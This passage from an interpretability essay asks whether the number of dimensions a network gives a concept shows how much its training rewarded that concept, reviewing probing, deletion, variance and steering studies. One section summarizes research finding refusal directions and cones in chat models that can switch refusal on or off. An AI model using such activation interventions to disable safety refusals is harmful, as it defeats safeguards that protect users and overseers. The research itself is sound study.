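Complexity is the hardest influence to correct for. Lampinen and colleagues could eliminate the gap between their easy and hard features only because they had designed both. They knew which four inputs determined parity, could list all 16 patterns, and could train the network again in a different order. Nobody can list the patterns of pixels that make an event physically impossible. In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues add that a different metric is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Ignoring variance would give irrelevant noise as much weight as the features the network uses. Editing the representation can confirm that a feature matters,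 but researchers usually use the same biased tools to choose what to edit, so they may overlook other features.

Matching is more promising than regression if the auditor compares the same concept in two networks. Heading is equally complex and can take the same number of values in both, so those influences largely cancel. The networks would still need the same architecture, training method and data, and differ only in how much the loss rewards heading. A developer could train such a pair, at least on a small scale. An auditor who has only one finished network can compare heading only with other concepts, which differ from it in complexity as well as in how much the loss rewards them.

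## Finding neglected and overweighted concepts

According to premise 5, an auditor can find neglected or overweighted concepts. To do so, the auditor needs an expected dimension to compare each count with. The first four premises don't provide one, so it has to come from elsewhere.

### Where an expected dimension could come from

One possible baseline is the concept's dimension in an untrained copy of the network. Random weights preserve much of the information in the input, so the comparison might separate what training added from what the architecture supplies. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this comparison for a different quantity, how well a layer's input can be recovered from its output. The gap between trained and random layers varied from model to model. Copying a single property of the trained weights into a random network, such as their singular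 values, also shifted the result in a consistent direction. Part of the gap may therefore come from general properties of the weights and have little to do with any particular concept.

Subtracting the untrained network's dimensionality from the trained network's can give absurd results. If the average activations for eight headings span seven dimensions before training, and training arranges them around a flat circle, they then span only two. The difference is minus five, even though the trained network may represent heading far better.

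It is fairer to compare the network with one that has the same architecture but a different objective. Suppose heading takes up 40 dimensions in a network that learned to predict hidden patches of video and 15 in one that learned to name objects. If networks with the same objective and different random seeds differ by much less than 25 dimensions, the auditor can attribute the gap to the objectives. But the gap doesn't show whether the first network has too many dimensions for heading or the second too few. To judge that, the auditor needs to know already that one of the networks serves the purpose well.

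Matched control concepts are the third candidate, and researchers already use something similar for probe accuracy. Hewitt and Liang proposed a measure called selectivity, which *Pareto Probing* (2020) defines as the difference between accuracy on a task and accuracy on a control version of it. If a probe reaches 90 per cent on parts of speech and 70 per cent on arbitrary labels for the same words, its selectivity is 20 points. In *ConceptTracer* (2026), Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner shuffled concept labels many times to estimate how strongly single neurons match a concept by chance. In a network for tabular medical data, fewer than 1 per cent of neurons passed the test.

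Such controls can show that a link between a concept and a representation is real, but not how strong it should be. Arbitrary labels are also a poor control for dimension because they usually give the same count as real ones, as the nonsense categories did. A better control would be a real concept that has the same number of values, frequency and complexity, and whose worth to the objective the auditor already knows. But an auditor who had several such controls would have much less need for the method.

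None of the three candidates takes account of what the network is for. That purpose usually requires a certain accuracy, such as knowing a ball's heading to within 10 degrees, and an auditor can test for it directly with the same labelled clips that a dimension count needs. Counting dimensions is therefore useful only if it reveals something that an accuracy test doesn't.

### Low dimension and neglect

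A low count may mean that the network barely represents the concept, that it stores the concept compactly, or that the probe failed. Suppose three networks each have a count of two for heading. In the first, every probe the auditor tries has an average error of about 75 degrees, where guessing gives 90. In the second, a linear probe's error is 3 degrees. In the third, a linear probe's error is 75 degrees but a nonlinear probe's is 3. Only the first network looks neglectful, and the auditor has to use the errors to tell it from the others, because the counts are the same. (Minority collapse is a case where geometry did expose neglect, but there the network also did badly on the rare classes.)

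Refusal in chat models is a useful test of whether low dimension indicates neglect, because developers deliberately train these models to decline harmful requests. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared successive versions of a small language model, OLMo 2 1B. The version without this training rarely refused, while all four later versions refused nearly all of the 60 harmful prompts, so training produced the behaviour. Yet Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in each chat model they examined that was necessary and sufficient for refusal. An auditor who treated low dimension as a sign of neglect would therefore have wrongly flagged refusal as neglected.

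A defender of premise 5 seems right to answer that the auditor should expect exactly one dimension, because refusing is a yes-or-no matter. But if the auditor should expect one dimension however much training rewards refusal, the auditor can't learn anything about the reward from finding one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, disputed the single direction itself. They searched for cones, which are sets of directions of the form

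λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

where b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another. In three dimensions, a cone of this kind is like the corner of a room, with the three edges and everything between them. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal by itself. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The control became less reliable as they added dimensions, and it deteriorated faster in smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that wider layers leave room for more such directions. The largest Qwen model they compared has 5,120 activations per layer and the smallest 1,536.

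This result is compatible with a decision that depends on a single number. Suppose a network performs a behaviour whenever u + v is above 1.5, where u and v are two activations that are both 1 on inputs that trigger the behaviour and 0 on the rest. Adding 2 to either activation triggers the behaviour, and setting either one to zero prevents it. The same is true of every direction between the two, so the behaviour has a two-dimensional cone, even though the decision depends only on the sum, which is one direction. The dimension of a cone counts the perpendicular directions that each control the behaviour on their own, and this can exceed the number of dimensions the behaviour needs.

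Directions at right angles don't necessarily act through separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues intervened on one refusal direction, a second direction at right angles to it became weaker in later layers. So they looked for directions that leave each other's strength unchanged throughout the network. They found several, though each new one controlled refusal less well than those before it. In one Gemma model, combining them had a larger effect than using only one, which is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are.

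The count also depends on what kind of refusal the auditor means. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but related categories had similar ones, and the categories appeared to share a common core. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured how many dimensions a subspace needs for reliable control of a behaviour, meaning that control improves, or at least does not get worse, up to that number and levels off beyond it. For safety refusals, the number was one in both models tested, and more than one choice of direction worked. When the model was instructed to refuse everything, even harmless questions, five dimensions were not enough.

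This appears to contradict a simple link between training effort and dimension, since the refusals that developers specifically train for need fewer dimensions than obeying an odd instruction. But Wang, Miehling and colleagues estimated the two subspaces differently. For safety refusals, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones, and for the general kind, they compared refusing answers with compliant ones. The second method may have found the wrong directions, in which case the failure at five dimensions is weak evidence of how many the behaviour takes up.

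Labunets came closer to a controlled experiment. He measured the stable rank of refusal, using the difference between each refused prompt's representation and the average representation of harmless prompts. Stable rank is the total squared length of these differences divided by the part that lies along their strongest direction, so it is one if they all lie on a single line. In the finished model, the stable rank was between about 1 and 3. He then trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different words, depending on the copy. He stopped training each copy once it refused at least 60 per cent of the time.

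The stable rank rose with the number of opening words, most clearly in the middle and later layers. A possible explanation is that the stable rank of the training targets rises too. If each target is a vector with a 1 for the correct opening word and 0 for every other word, the stable rank of the targets is one divided by the frequency of the most common opening word. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 8 if eight words are equally common. An auditor comparing these copies might conclude that training had rewarded some of them more for refusing, when they differed mainly in how varied their wording was. The experiment covers one behaviour in one small model, but it clearly shows that dimension can change while the rate of the behaviour stays about the same.

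### Information that the task does not need

A high count would indicate overweighting only if networks devoted few dimensions to concepts they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested a related assumption about probe accuracy in the experiment mentioned earlier. They trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks saw only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help, while others were trained on equally many pairs drawn from the full collection. They repeated this for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

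A probe could read tense from the representations about equally well whether tense had been constant or had varied in training. For one type of network, its accuracy was 82.8 per cent when tense had been constant and 82.9 per cent when it had varied, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Across four types of network and three properties, the two figures always differed by less than three percentage points. The program that sorted sentences by tense was only about 89 per cent accurate, so the "constant" data probably still contained a little variation, but hardly enough to explain such close agreement.

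Much of the information came from an earlier objective, because the networks started from word embeddings that other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent for the same type of network. Accuracy was still above chance and almost the same whether or not tense varied in training.

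They also built an artificial task in which the network judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Shrinking the layer made the *c* harder to detect without hurting performance on the task. This agrees with the toy models, in which a network has to drop features only when dimensions are scarce. An irrelevant property that an auditor finds in a wide layer may therefore be there only because the layer had dimensions to spare.

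### Whether the network uses what it encodes

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted properties from BERT to see which ones it used to predict words. They repeatedly erased each property from the last layer and measured how far word-prediction accuracy fell from its original 94 per cent. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The last column below subtracts the drop caused by this control.

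| Property | Number of values | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion (%) | Fall in word accuracy (points) | Fall beyond random deletion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 41 | 738 | 76.0 | 87.1 | 5.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 45 | 585 | 89.5 | 81.8 | 44.2 |
| Broad part of speech | 12 | 264 | 92.3 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Type of name | 19 | 133 | 93.5 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
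| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 85.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 | 83.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Phrase boundaries were easy for a probe to read but apparently useless at this stage, since word prediction improved slightly when they were removed. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much deleting that property hurt word prediction.

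The number of directions puts all six properties in exactly the order of the damage, a much closer match than probe accuracy gives, but deleting more directions does more damage whatever they contain. Deleting 738 random directions out of BERT's 768 lowered accuracy by 81.8 points. When the damage from random deletion is subtracted, grammatical relation drops from first place to fourth, and the rank correlation between directions and damage falls from 1 to about 0.64, based on only six properties. This correction may understate the damage specific to grammatical relation, since random deletion had left so little accuracy to lose.

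When the words to be predicted were hidden, as they mostly are in BERT's training, the count again matched the order of the raw damage but not the order after subtracting the control. The procedure deleted 820 directions for grammatical relation in a space of 768 dimensions, so some of them must have overlapped. Deleting phrase boundaries now lowered performance slightly, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. A model can therefore use a property in one setting but not in another, so an auditor should run the test on the kind of input used in training.

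More precise deletion tells an auditor more about which properties a network uses, but the number of dimensions deleted becomes less informative. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared repeated erasure with mean projection and LEACE, which delete far less. In two of three cases, random deletion hurt the model more than repeated erasure did, which never happened with the other two methods. But the number of values a property can take limits how many dimensions LEACE can delete, so the count reveals less about the network.

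### An audit based on variance

The closest thing to a working audit of this kind measures shares of variance. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) divides each layer's variance among a list of concepts and the outcome the network predicts. The method, ICON, first finds the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts what these account for and repeats the search on what is left. It then divides the variance of each combination among the original concepts, starting with the one with the largest weight. The shares and an unexplained remainder add up to one.

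Suppose a patient's sex predicts 30 per cent of a layer's variance and income predicts 6 per cent, but only because income correlates with sex. Separate regressions would attribute 6 per cent to income, whereas ICON would attribute 30 per cent to sex and none to income, leaving 70 per cent unexplained. This is a convention for handling overlap, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, and it would give the wrong answer if the network relied on the weaker of two correlated concepts.

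They validated the method in three ways, starting with simulated images whose causes they had specified. Of 100 candidate concepts, 85 could not influence the images, though many correlated with concepts that did. They calculated the true shares by intervening on the causes, then compared them with ICON's estimates in 90 trained networks. The error scale runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for none. In the last two hidden layers, ICON's median errors were 0.34 and 0.22, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, a standard regression measure was slightly more accurate.

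Next, they added a shortcut to the data, as a test of premise 5 requires. They pasted a microscope-lens effect onto between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin images, and trained a network on each of the ten versions. Across these networks, ICON's share for the lens at the output, out of all the listed concepts and outcomes, rose from about 0 to 43 per cent. The accuracy that came from using the lens also rose, to 7 percentage points. When the lens appeared only in the test pictures, so that the network had never learned to use it, ICON gave it less than 1 per cent in the last two layers, while a linear probe gave it up to 12 per cent.

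Counting dimensions could hardly have achieved this. The lens is either present or absent, so its two class means span at most one dimension in all ten networks. The early layers of the clean network also encoded the lens before later layers filtered it out, so an auditor who looked only at an early layer could have wrongly concluded that the network relied on it.

The third validation used brain scans, where nobody knew the right answer. ICON attributed a network's predictions of binge drinking mainly to the participant's sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0 to 53.3 per cent, with chance at 50 per cent. For a second network, which predicted age, ICON attributed about 77 per cent of the variance in the predictions to age and almost none to other listed concepts. Rane and colleagues could test six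 of those other concepts on unusual groups of participants, and the network's errors did not change significantly for any of the six.

These results make ICON a credible way to find shortcuts, with two reservations. First, the "true" share in the simulation is also a share of variance, so the simulation doesn't test whether a concept's share of variance matches how much the network relies on it. Complexity bias is a reason to doubt that it does, since a hard feature can control the output while accounting for little variance. Second, the skin-image experiment is unusually easy to judge, because a microscope lens should have no influence on a diagnosis and any share well above zero is too much. Motion direction in a video network should have a share above zero, but ICON doesn't determine how large that share should be.

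### Geometry and steering

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compared dimension with other geometric measures for a different purpose, to predict how well a language model can be steered by adding a vector to its activations. For each of 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, they computed the vector by averaging the differences between the model's representations of paired preferred and rejected answers. They defined steerability as how steeply the degree to which the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one rises as the vector gets stronger. They built the vectors from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half, in six models.

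TwoNN estimates of the differences' intrinsic dimension were the weakest of four predictors, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.39. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖μ‖² / (total variance of preferred answers + total variance of rejected answers),

where μ is the average difference. Its correlations ran from 0.69 to 0.82. After controlling for layer, the overall correlation was 0.07 for dimension and 0.74 for the signal-to-noise ratio. Higher dimension went with better steering in the truthfulness and safety datasets and with worse steering in the personality datasets, so an auditor couldn't even settle on which direction was a warning sign.

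Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial activations with a known feature direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. Dimension had a rank correlation of −0.42 across all the artificial set-ups, but the median correlation within a single set-up was practically zero, so dimension had picked up differences between the set-ups. These results don't refute premise 3, because a concept can be easy to steer without having been very valuable in training. But dimension added little in one of the few direct comparisons with simpler statistics.

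### A test with known answers

No published study appears to have recovered a network's known objective from the dimensions of its concepts. ICON's simulation comes closest, but it recovers shares of variance. The missing experiment would take fairly little compute, because small networks with a separate output for each concept, like those of Lampinen and colleagues, would be enough.

1. Researchers choose perhaps eight independent concepts that differ in complexity, frequency and number of values. The training loss is w₁L₁ + … + w₈L₈, where Lᵢ is the error on concept i and wᵢ is its weight. They draw the weights at random for each network, from zero to some large value, so that every concept is heavily weighted in some networks and ignored in others.
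2. They train several hundred networks with narrow and wide layers, save copies at several stages, and repeat each set of weights with different random seeds.
3. A second team, which doesn't know the weights, measures each concept's dimension with estimators chosen in advance. It fits a formula for predicting weight from dimension on some of the networks and applies the formula to the rest, including an architecture that it hasn't seen.
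4. The same team makes rival predictions from the accuracy of a simple probe, and from how much the network's answers change when a precise deletion removes the concept, less the effect of random deletions.

For a fair comparison, the deletion test should score the answers without the weights, since anyone who had the weighted loss could read the weights off it. In the linear bottleneck described earlier, physical possibility has one dimension at every weight between 1/9 and 16/9, a sixteenfold range. Deleting that dimension raises the unweighted error by 3² = 9 throughout the range, so neither the dimension count nor the deletion test can narrow down the weight within it. A network that has learned every concept perfectly may retain even less information about the weights. Dimension is most likely to reveal the weights in narrow layers and in networks whose training stopped early, so the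 results for those should be reported separately.

Dimension would need separate scores on two tasks. The first is ranking the same concept across networks with different weights. Success there would support premise 3 and help a developer who can train a comparison network. The second is ranking different concepts within one network, which is what an auditor with a single finished network needs. Dimension might succeed at the first task and still fail at the second. On either task, it would have to predict better than probe accuracy and deletion combined, because those use the same labelled examples and take no more work.

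The test could also estimate how often an audit raises false alarms. For each network, the researchers would list beforehand the concepts a stated purpose requires, then count how many neglected ones the dimension measure flags and how many adequately represented ones it flags by mistake. Adding a planted shortcut would allow the same counts for overweighted concepts. If the method passed, the next step would be to test a larger network trained on natural video, with some clips repeated to raise the value of motion direction by a known amount.
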